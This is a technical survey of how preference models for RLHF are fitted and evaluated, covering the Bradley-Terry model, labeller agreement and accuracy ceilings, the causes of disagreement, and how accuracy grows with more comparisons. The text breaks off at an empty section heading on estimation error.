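Scores can fail to fit the choices even when there is no cycle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test: scores can reproduce the choices only if the log odds around every loop of responses add up to zero. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of choosing one response over another equal the gap between their scores. Suppose 73% of people choose A over B and 73% choose B over C. Each gap is 1.0, so the gap between A and C must be 2.0, and 88% must choose A over C. If the real figure is 80%, the model will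 get some probabilities wrong, even though most people still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C.

Bai and colleagues were also concerned about putting preferences on a single scale. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, they would expect A's real lead over C to be less than 4. They looked into this when their preference models overestimated how much crowdworkers would like assistants trained on the scores. Recalculating the ratings from the models' pairwise choices made little difference. A much larger part of the error came from the prompts, which differed from the conversations that crowdworkers had.

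Training still produces scores when the formula is wrong. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that it finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They tested this on two artificial datasets, one that followed the formula and one altered so that it didn't. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. More data brought the model closer to the best available scores on both datasets, but on the second even those scores give wrong probabilities.

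Because of this weighting, the choice of pairs can change what the model learns. In the example with three groups, if the developer collects only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the model fits both perfectly but predicts that 80% of people will choose A over C, when two thirds would choose C. Collecting more comparisons of the same pairs would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong prediction.

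Pukdee and colleagues also offer developers a way to check whether the Bradley-Terry model suits their data. For a given prompt, knowing the chosen response should not help predict the rejected one. Data strongly violates this condition when someone wrote the chosen response by editing the rejected one, as Bai and colleagues' workers did in a few comparisons.

Differences between groups of people are harder to detect from pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the labellers rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because B would always come second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

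A good fit does not guarantee good scores either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers labellers who overlook some qualities of a response and fall back on habits, such as favouring a familiar format or a short answer. Choices that follow a consistent habit pass the log-odds test and fit the formula perfectly. The scores then reproduce people's hurried choices, which may be the reverse of what they would choose after careful thought.

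Sun and colleagues think the exact formula matters less, because a developer who only wants to find the best response just needs the scores to be in the right order. They propose a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and uses the classifier's output as the score. They found it effective in experiments with more than 12,000 training runs.

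The argument that scores only need to rank responses correctly is a good one when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which balances raising the average score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the size of the gaps between scores matters too. The argument also assumes that a true order exists, which is false when preferences form a cycle.

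Other models do not score responses on a single scale. The General Preference Model, described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), represents each response as a list of numbers and calculates the preference between two responses from both lists. This lets it represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, but a response no longer has a single score for a developer to maximize. Lambert's textbook still treats the Bradley-Terry version as the standard one, and reports that none of the many proposed changes to its loss has become established practice.

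### Models that write a judgment

A generative preference model writes out its judgment instead of calculating a score. The developer gives a language model a prompt, two responses and judging instructions much like those for human workers. The model usually writes a short explanation before naming a winner or a tie. Some developers use a general-purpose assistant, and others train a model specifically to judge. Because it processes both responses together, a generative model can express preferences that scores on a single scale can't represent, but its verdict may change when the order of the responses is reversed. Developers often tell it to ignore the order and length of the responses. According to Lambert's textbook, generative models tend to do worse than score-based ones on tests of preference models.

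## How accurate can a preference model be when people disagree?

Suppose 70 people in 100 prefer one response to another. The most accurate prediction a preference model can make is the majority's choice, which is still wrong for the other 30 people. Disagreement therefore limits the model's accuracy, and more comparisons can't raise that limit.

Researchers can rarely calculate the highest accuracy a preference model could reach directly, because most pairs get only one label. They usually report the agreement rate instead, which is how often two people who judge the same pair make the same choice. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

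### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues found that two labellers who judged the same pair in the training data made the same choice 72% of the time. On a subset where the same small model had written both summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is probably noise, since the standard errors were 2 and 4 points, respectively. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most skilled labellers on the easiest pairs. The hardest pairs contained two summaries from a single model trained with RLHF, while the easiest contained one summary by a model and one by a person.

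Later projects report similar rates on very different material. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. All the experts had at least a master's degree, yet two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71.4% of the time. The researchers had first removed the weaker reports, so the reports being compared were close in quality.

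Agreement also depends on the question. For the benchmark *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70% of the time about which response was more helpful, but 86% of the time about which was more harmless. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, compared each person's choice with those of other people. Agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

The figure of about 63% from Bai and colleagues measures something different, because it compares researchers' judgements with those of crowdworkers, who were judging replies to their own messages. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their sample of about 320 comparisons was poor, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

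### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose each label in a test set comes from one person picked at random. For any pair, let *q* be the share of people who prefer the more popular response, so *q* lies between 0.5 and 1. A model with no information about who is judging does best by picking the more popular response, which is right with probability *q*. The ceiling on its accuracy is therefore the average of *q* over all the pairs.

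Two people agree if both choose the popular response, which has probability *q*², or if both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − *q*)². This gives two formulas:

ceiling *C* = mean of *q*

agreement *A* = mean of *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If every pair split 80–20, for example, the ceiling would be 80% but the agreement rate only 68%.

An agreement rate doesn't determine the ceiling, because different mixtures of easy and hard pairs can produce the same rate. It does limit the range. Let *d* be the popular response's lead, 2*q* − 1. For a single pair, the best accuracy is then (1 + *d*)/2 and the agreement rate is (1 + *d*²)/2. Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, and so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. There is also an upper limit, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The average lead therefore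 can't exceed √(2*A* − 1). Putting the two limits together:

*A* ≤ *C* ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 × √(2*A* − 1)

For an agreement rate of 72%, the ceiling lies between 72% and 83%.

The ceiling is 72% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. In this case, 44% of the pairs are unanimous, and no model can beat chance on the other 56%. A test full of evenly split pairs would show little gain from extra data, however good the data was. The ceiling is 83% if every pair splits 83–17. Real datasets contain both obvious and difficult pairs, so their ceilings are presumably between 72% and 83%.

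The calculation assumes that agreement was measured among people from the same population as those who labelled the test set. Bai and colleagues' 63% doesn't meet this condition because it measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. Crowdworkers could differ from the researchers on 37% of pairs and still agree perfectly with one another, which would make the ceiling for predicting crowdworkers 100%. A model that could identify the labeller, perhaps from their writing style, might also exceed a ceiling calculated without that information.

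### Matching one person is not the limit

Stiennon and colleagues note that the largest preference model in this comparison, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with labellers on news summaries nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.5% of the time against 66.9%). The model may still have had room to improve, because when two labellers agree 66.9% of the time, the ceiling on a model's accuracy could be as high as 79%.

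A person predicts other people's choices poorly because each person sometimes holds the minority view. A model that always picks the more popular response avoids this, so it can match people's choices more often than a single person does, even if the measurement has no error and the model judges quality no better than people do. In *HREF*, an automatic judge matched people's choices 67.4% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a person.

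Stiennon and colleagues' model was also slightly ahead of individual labellers on two of the four sets of summaries below, though the differences are well within the margin of error. In each set, a single model wrote both summaries in every pair.

| Pairs of summaries | Two labellers agree | Preference model agrees with a labeller | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, by a small model trained to imitate people | 68.6% | 70.8% | 69–80% |
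| Reddit posts, by a larger model trained to imitate people | 70.8% | 69.7% | 71–82% |
| Reddit posts, by a model trained with RLHF | 60.4% | 62.3% | 60–73% |
| News articles, by a model trained to imitate people | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67–79% |

There is some direct evidence that the ceiling is above the agreement rate. On the first set, the combined verdict of at least three labellers matched another labeller's choice 74.4% of the time, with a standard error of 2 points. If a few people can predict someone's choice that well, the ceiling must be at least about 74%, and it is probably higher because such a small group will sometimes pick the less popular summary.

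The agreement rate of 71.4% in Lv and colleagues' study is the lowest value that the accuracy ceiling could have, but they treat it as a practical upper bound and conclude that their system, at 65.7% accuracy, had closed most of the gap. Their test labels are also majority votes of three experts, which are easier to predict than individual choices. If 83% of people would choose the better-liked report in every pair, a majority of three would choose it 92% of the time, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 71% to 92%.

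Collecting three labels per pair can't narrow this range. The chance that three people are unanimous is 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*), and the chance that two people agree is 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*). Both depend only on *q*(1 − *q*), so the rate of unanimous votes gives no information beyond the agreement rate. A developer needs at least four labels on some pairs to find out whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few hard cases.

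Even five labels per pair can overstate the ceiling on accuracy, because one side always wins and, in a panel that small, its share of the votes exaggerates the consensus. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs with five raters per pair, gives two estimates of the ceiling. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of raters on the majority side. The second, 76.7%, assumes that a model predicts perfectly when at least four raters agree and guesses on 3–2 splits. If all five raters tossed coins, both methods would give a ceiling of about 69%, although no model could do better than 50%.

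### How the choice of test pairs changes the number

In the table, the same preference model is 70.8% accurate on one set of Reddit summaries and 62.3% accurate on a second, but people also agreed with each other less about the second set.

Selecting labels by confidence can have a larger effect on measured accuracy. Suppose labellers split 90–10 on half the pairs in a test set and 55–45 on the other half. A model that always picks the more popular response matches 72.5% of individual labels. If the developer removes the close pairs, the same model scores 90%.

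Developers select test pairs this way, often for good reasons, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their confidence thresholds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied assistants that remember facts about their users, tested its models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This cut the 821 usable judgments to 291, and the best model predicted 72.8% of those 291. Removing unclear labels is sensible for finding out which of two models is better, because such labels obscure the difference, but not for comparing accuracy across different tests.

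People can be confident in their labels and still disagree with each other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair. In 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% of those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, some people strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other. Removing hesitant labels would not remove these disagreements.

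Removing the pairs on which people disagree raises the agreement rate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa above 0.8. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more than small ones. NVIDIA attributes the high agreement partly to careful recruitment and partly to the removal of outlying labels and high-disagreement samples. When Zhang and colleagues put the removed samples back into the earlier HelpSteer2, they got 0.389. The datasets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

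*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) audited HelpSteer3 and found little disagreement left in it. When the other annotators of a pair all favoured the same response, a further annotator agreed with them 100% of the time if their preferences were strong and 96.35% of the time if they were weak. The highest accuracy a preference model can reach is therefore much higher on such data than on the choices of ordinary users.

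### Is disagreement a mistake?

The ceiling calculation is the same whether people disagree because they make mistakes or because they want different things, but the cause affects what a developer should do. If each pair has a right answer that labellers sometimes miss, the developer should try to cancel out the errors. But if people have different preferences, cancelling out the minority's labels removes information about what those people want.

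There is good evidence that some disagreement comes from error. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and 65–80% of the time otherwise. Discussion probably revealed details that some had missed, though it may also have led some to defer to others. Combining labels also helps, since the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers' choices more often than a single label did.

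Some labellers don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. They blurred the text except where the reader pointed the mouse, to record what each person read. People disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. Labellers who went back to a response tended to agree more with others, while those who read for a long time or moved often between sections tended to agree less. In one example, the prompt asked for flavourings for beef patties. A labeller rejected a suggestion of teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix and chose a response that said the most interesting thing about mayonnaise was its use as a weapon. This looks more like a mistake than a matter of taste, although the labeller may have found the response funny.

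Supporters of the error view can also cite stable averages, though lasting differences in preference could produce them too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of ways to place advertisements in AI responses and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. The averages would be just as stable if 60% of people consistently liked one placement and 40% consistently liked another. A reliable average is useful for ranking placements, but it doesn't show why people disagree.

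Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. They found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one model used 356 words to answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and another used 53. A reader could reasonably want either. Other prompts had more than one sensible reading. When the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database and another displayed a command prompt. Errors in the responses, which some people may have missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% and 24% of cases.

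Zhang and colleagues inferred these causes from the responses, without asking the labellers. Two responses that differ in length may divide people for some other reason, so the percentages rest only on plausible explanations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* provides independent evidence that some of the difference between people is systematic. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained preference models on four of the groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group they had not seen 69.6% of the time. Purely random mistakes wouldn't favour familiar labellers. The gap is small, though, which suggests that most of what the models learned applied to both sets of labellers.

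### Preferences that change when you ask again

A third possibility is that some people have no settled preference to report. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested this by showing ten people the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. A move to "about the same" seems to have counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, but people matched their own earlier choices about as often as they match other people's in many studies. Some of the apparent disagreement between people probably comes from individuals being inconsistent in their own choices.

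Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether labels reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. They studied two datasets in which people gave ratings on scales of up to 100 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but gave 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. The researchers classified 44 large changes in ratings of identical exchanges, attributing 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences made up on the spot. Only one case looked like a genuine preference that was still forming.

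When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from the harm dataset, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence against the usual view that inconsistency is random and averages out. Part of that link may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, so inconsistency can't explain all of the 18.6%, and the new verdicts aren't necessarily right.

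Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which weakens the objection that it came from inattention. A stronger objection is that they studied ratings, and people tend to be more reliable when they compare. They also accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. Their argument applies best to contested questions of value, where the repeat test of ten people gives little guidance.

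Other researchers train on the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed, and still gave it 66% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but the model still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. They did better with models that predict a range of scores for each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a group of models on the fraction of people who prefer each response, so that the share of models preferring a response can match the share of people who do.

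These methods preserve an even split but don't show whether it comes from opposing groups or from indifference. Asking the same people again would separate the two cases, because people with strong preferences should mostly repeat their choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small share of questions to do this, but they have not shown whether filtering or reweighting labels by consistency improves a preference model.

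## How much does accuracy rise as comparisons are added?

In the two best-known studies, preference models became about one percentage point more accurate each time the data doubled. At that rate, a team with 50,000 comparisons would need 50,000 more to gain one point, and another 100,000 to gain the next. On other datasets, researchers have measured gains of nearly two points per doubling, and in one case more than four.

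### Summaries and conversations

Stiennon and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons (three doublings) adds a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest (just over six doublings) adds about 11. Labelling had taken thousands of hours, so training a larger model may well have been a cheaper way to raise accuracy than collecting more comparisons.

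Bai and colleagues asked directly whether a team should spend its money on more data or on larger models. They fitted this formula to the results on their helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of comparisons. For a network with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%. The largest network tested had 52 billion parameters, so this figure is a slight extrapolation.

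Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm. Doubling the data adds 1.0 point of accuracy with natural logarithms, 0.5 with base 10 and 1.5 with base 2. They almost certainly meant natural logarithms, because in another appendix, where they convert Elo points into scores, they treat log 10 divided by 400 as about 1/174, which is true only for the natural logarithm.

On that reading, ten times as much data adds 3.5 points. Doubling the number of parameters adds 0.5 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 1.6. The formula gives these accuracies for the smallest and largest networks that Bai and colleagues trained:

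| Comparisons | 13 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62.6% | 68.4% |
| 20,000 | 63.7% | 69.5% |
| 40,000 | 64.7% | 70.5% |
| 80,000 | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| 160,000 | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| 800,000 | 69.2% | 75.0% |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations, because the formula describes a dataset of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. If the formula held for larger datasets, a team with 80,000 comparisons would need about 2.2 million to gain 5 points of accuracy and about 63 million to gain 10.

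The formula must eventually fail because it has no upper limit. With 100 billion parameters, it predicts accuracy above 100% beyond about 10 trillion comparisons. It also predicts 55% after a single comparison, which may be reasonable because these networks had already trained on comparisons from public websites and so probably started above 50%.

The two studies agree about the effect of adding data but not about the effect of model size. In Bai and colleagues' formula, doubling the data raises accuracy as much as making the network 4.4 times larger, whereas in Stiennon and colleagues' figures, doubling the size of the network raises accuracy as much as tripling the data.

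Bai and colleagues found that the formula fit less well when they trained on helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons together, with less regular curves than when they trained on either kind alone. They attribute this to how different the two kinds of data are. A model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so adding comparisons of one kind can lower accuracy on the other.

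The other exception was Stiennon and colleagues' own summarization data. When Bai and colleagues trained on it, they saw a fairly sharp change in behaviour between networks with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion. They didn't try to fit a formula to these results, and they suggest the change may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues' figure of 1.8 points per doubling of model size may therefore average over a range in which some doublings helped much more than others.

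### A steeper curve and a longer one

OpenAI measured a steeper gain from data for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searches the web and answers questions with references. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. OpenAI trained a preference model on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Each doubling of the comparisons added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model's parameters added about 0.4.

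| Material | Comparisons used for training | Parameters | Gain per doubling of data | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Requests for help in conversation | Up to about 90,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |
| Answers researched on the web | Up to about 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |

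The gains from adding data are fairly similar, but the gains from larger networks differ more than fourfold. The 0.4 is a rough figure because OpenAI used only three network sizes for the web answers and found the trend noisy.

Accuracy rises faster with data in the bottom row, possibly because early comparisons help more and this curve ends at 16,000. Another possible reason is that OpenAI pooled answers from models of several sizes and training methods, and people may have found some of those answers easy to tell apart. Separating the two explanations would require measuring accuracy on one dataset over a much wider range of comparisons.

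Meta came closest to measuring this while developing its chat models. Each week it trained preference models of several sizes on all the comparisons collected so far. The total doubled eight times over the 14 batches, to about 1.4 million. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data. Accuracy was still rising at the end, which Meta took as a sign that more labels would bring further improvement. Meta plotted the results but didn't fit a slope to them.

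That conclusion is fair, but even a small further gain would take many more labels. The final batch of about 250,000 comparisons increased the total by only 21%, or a little over a quarter of a doubling. At one point per doubling, those labels would have raised accuracy by about 0.3 points.

Meta's final helpfulness model was 63.2% accurate on the company's helpfulness test, well below what Bai and colleagues' formula gives for far fewer comparisons. This gap doesn't show that Meta's data was worse, because Meta's test included pairs that workers had found almost equal. The model was 54.7% accurate on those pairs and 80.7% accurate on pairs where workers had called one response significantly better.

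A more serious problem is that Meta trained its later preference models on newer data as well as more data. The company kept improving the chat models that wrote the responses, and it warns that a preference model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on responses from the latest version. For its final tests, Meta pooled 1,000 held-out comparisons from each batch. If it used the same pool to draw the curve, the early preference models were tested on kinds of response missing from their training data. Some of the rise would then come from training on more recent responses. Meta could have separated the two effects by shuffling all 14 batches together and training on random fractions of the combined data.

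### The first few thousand comparisons

Human labels are expensive, which makes it hard to study many combinations of data and model size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labellers with a "gold" preference model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the labels for testing and trained preference models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of the rest.

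Gao and colleagues found that models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The researchers measured loss on held-out comparisons instead of accuracy, so their results don't show how many percentage points accuracy rises each time the number of comparisons doubles.

The threshold might exist because a model needs a minimum number of training steps, whatever data it trains on. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a preference model with four passes through the same comparisons, then optimized responses against it. The gold model scored these responses no higher than after a single pass. Scores were substantially higher after a single pass through four times as many different comparisons, so the models needed new comparisons, not just more training steps.

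Surprisingly, larger models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues say some of their other internal results contradict this finding, so it may be a quirk of their setup.

The threshold may not apply to every project either. For 2,000 comparisons and a network with 52 billion parameters, Bai and colleagues' formula gives 66%, well above chance. They had already trained their networks on public comparisons, which plausibly explains the difference because the networks had learned something about which responses people prefer. Noise in the human labels can't explain it, because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and should have been easier to learn from than people's choices.

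### Some datasets run out sooner than others

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained the same networks on four public datasets to see how much the accuracy curve depends on the data. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's comparisons; SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety; a set of Arena votes; and UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated labels. The networks had 350 million, 1 billion or 7 billion parameters.

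Accuracy rose fastest on SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of the comparisons, depending on the network. Across all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter networks gained less per doubling than the smaller ones.

This conflicts with Gao and colleagues, whose larger models generally improved faster, and with Bai and colleagues' formula, which gives every network the same gain. Some of the conflict may arise because the studies covered different parts of the curve. Gao and colleagues tracked models from near-chance performance, where a larger network has more room to outperform a smaller one. If a capable network gets most of its possible improvement from a dataset's first few thousand comparisons, it has less to gain from the rest.

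Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needs to reach 95% of its final accuracy. For HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the comparisons were enough, depending on the network, while SafeRLHF took at least half. They recommend that anyone releasing a new dataset report how much the full dataset adds over a sample of 10% to 25%.

The HH-RLHF result is equivalent to a gain of one point per doubling of the data, so it doesn't show that Anthropic wasted most of its labels. If a model trained on the full dataset is 70% accurate, 95% of that is 66.5%. This 3.5-point drop is what Bai and colleagues' formula predicts for a tenth of the data. Percentage of final accuracy also overstates how much a model has learned, because random guessing is right 50% of the time, which is already 71% of the final accuracy.

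The same problem affects Shen and colleagues' test of label noise, in which they reversed 30% of the labels at random. Models kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy when trained on UltraFeedback or the Arena votes, 85% to 94% on SafeRLHF, and 79% to 93% on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as fairly robust. That description is generous for the worst case, a network with 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. If it had been 70% accurate with the original labels, its accuracy would have fallen to 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

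Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels does less damage than you might expect because it doesn't change which response is more popular. If people split 80–20 on a pair, reversing 30% of their labels turns this into 62–38. A model with enough data would still favour the same response, but less confidently. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, their models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%.

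Noisy labels still increase the amount of data needed, because a small lead is harder to detect than a large one. In the example, the lead shrinks from 60 points to 24, and it takes roughly six times as many labels to establish the smaller lead with the same confidence. If accuracy rises by one point per doubling of the data, having a sixth of the data lowers accuracy by about 2.6 points, or roughly 4% of an accuracy of 70%. The actual losses were a little larger on UltraFeedback and the Arena votes, at 5% to 8%, and reached 7% to 21% on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suspect that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with, because the confidence of models trained on them fell sooner as more labels were reversed.

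They also measured how similar the two responses in each pair were, expecting a model to learn more from pairs that differ clearly. HH-RLHF contained many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter network but made little difference to the larger ones. Similarity alone therefore doesn't explain why accuracy rises faster on one dataset than on another as comparisons are added.

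### Accuracy on whose comparisons?

All these curves measure accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same collection as the training data. A model can do better on such a test by learning what people in general prefer, or by learning the habits of a particular group of workers and the quirks of particular response models, so the curves don't show which it has learned.

Shen and colleagues tested whether adding comparisons improves accuracy using RewardBench, a benchmark that tests preference models on chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Adding data from the same source often did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from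 HH-RLHF.

The ordinary curves are reliable for predicting the same workers' choices about similar responses, but the gain of one point per doubling is probably optimistic for a model that will be used on other requests. Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on news articles and found that one with 6.7 billion parameters was about 4 points more accurate than one with 1.3 billion, but they didn't report how accuracy on news changed with the number of Reddit comparisons.

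### How precise are the slopes?

Bai and colleagues trained each network once through the whole dataset and tested it along the way. They treated its accuracy after 20,000 comparisons as the accuracy that a dataset of 20,000 would give. This takes much less compute than training a separate model for each amount of data, and it is a reasonable approximation because at that point the network has been trained on only those comparisons from the dataset.

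The curve may still underestimate the accuracy a model can reach with a small dataset. Bai and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, whereas developers often lower it toward the end of training to help the network converge. A team with only 20,000 comparisons could lower it too, and might get a better model than the curve suggests. If lowering the rate helps small datasets more than large ones, the true gain from extra data is smaller than the formula implies. The size of this effect can't be determined from a single pass.

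Measurement error is also a problem when the gains are this small. Holding back 5% of the 96,000 helpfulness comparisons leaves about 4,800 for testing. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, nearly as large as the gain from doubling the data. The slope is more reliable, because the researchers fitted it to many measurements and used the same test pairs throughout. But if a team doubles its data, retrains once and sees no improvement, that is very weak evidence that more data doesn't help.

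Most of these studies cover too narrow a range of dataset sizes to show the shape of the curve. For example, a curve that approaches a ceiling of 80%, with each doubling of the data closing about a tenth of the remaining gap, can match Bai and colleagues' formula at both 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. Between those sizes, the two curves never differ by much more than 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a test set of ordinary size. At 1.28 million comparisons, however, the formula gives 75.7% and the curve with a ceiling gives 74.4%. Stiennon and colleagues' data also covered only three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons.

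Forecasts also depend on the next batch of comparisons resembling the previous ones, which it rarely does. Bai and colleagues changed their pool of workers during the project and think the quality of the work probably improved. They also kept replacing the models that wrote the responses. Their preference models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores, and accuracy fell further as they raised the score threshold. The possible reasons they give are that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the dataset contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. As a team's assistant improves, more of its new comparisons will be between two high-scoring responses, so accuracy on new comparisons could stay flat or fall while the preference model gets better at judging the old ones.

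### More pairs or more prompts

A team can double its comparisons by collecting new prompts or by collecting more responses to the prompts it already has. The usual accuracy curves don't distinguish between the two. Bai and colleagues collected about four comparisons per conversation, so 80,000 of their comparisons came from only about 20,000 conversations.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared adding solutions per question with adding questions, using a pool of 11,000 mathematics questions. One set of experiments used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from 1,375 to 11,000. The two sets overlap in size. For example, 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each both give 55,000 examples.

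Hou and colleagues tested how well models picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. For the same number of training examples, models trained on more questions were consistently better, and their advantage was larger with 64 solutions. Adding more solutions to the same questions also helped, but less.

These models learned from labels that marked each solution as correct or incorrect, not from people's choices, so the size of the effect may differ for models trained on human comparisons. The direction is probably the same. Comparisons on the same prompt share its topic and difficulties, so each extra one is likely to teach a model less than a comparison on a new prompt would.

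In the most detailed recent work on data volume, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons and measured the quality of the responses obtained, not the accuracy of the preference model. They added data only by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each. The figure of one point of accuracy per doubling of data therefore still rests mainly on human comparisons from 2020 to 2022, and a team that doubles its data by reusing old prompts should probably expect a smaller gain.

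## Why does each doubling of the data add so little?

Diminishing returns are normal in statistics, but it is harder to explain why preference models improve so slowly when they still seem to have room to improve. The answer affects how much a better labelling protocol can help. Some changes to the protocol would add the same number of percentage points of accuracy at every dataset size. Others would increase the gain from each doubling, so their benefit would grow with the dataset.

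### Estimation error

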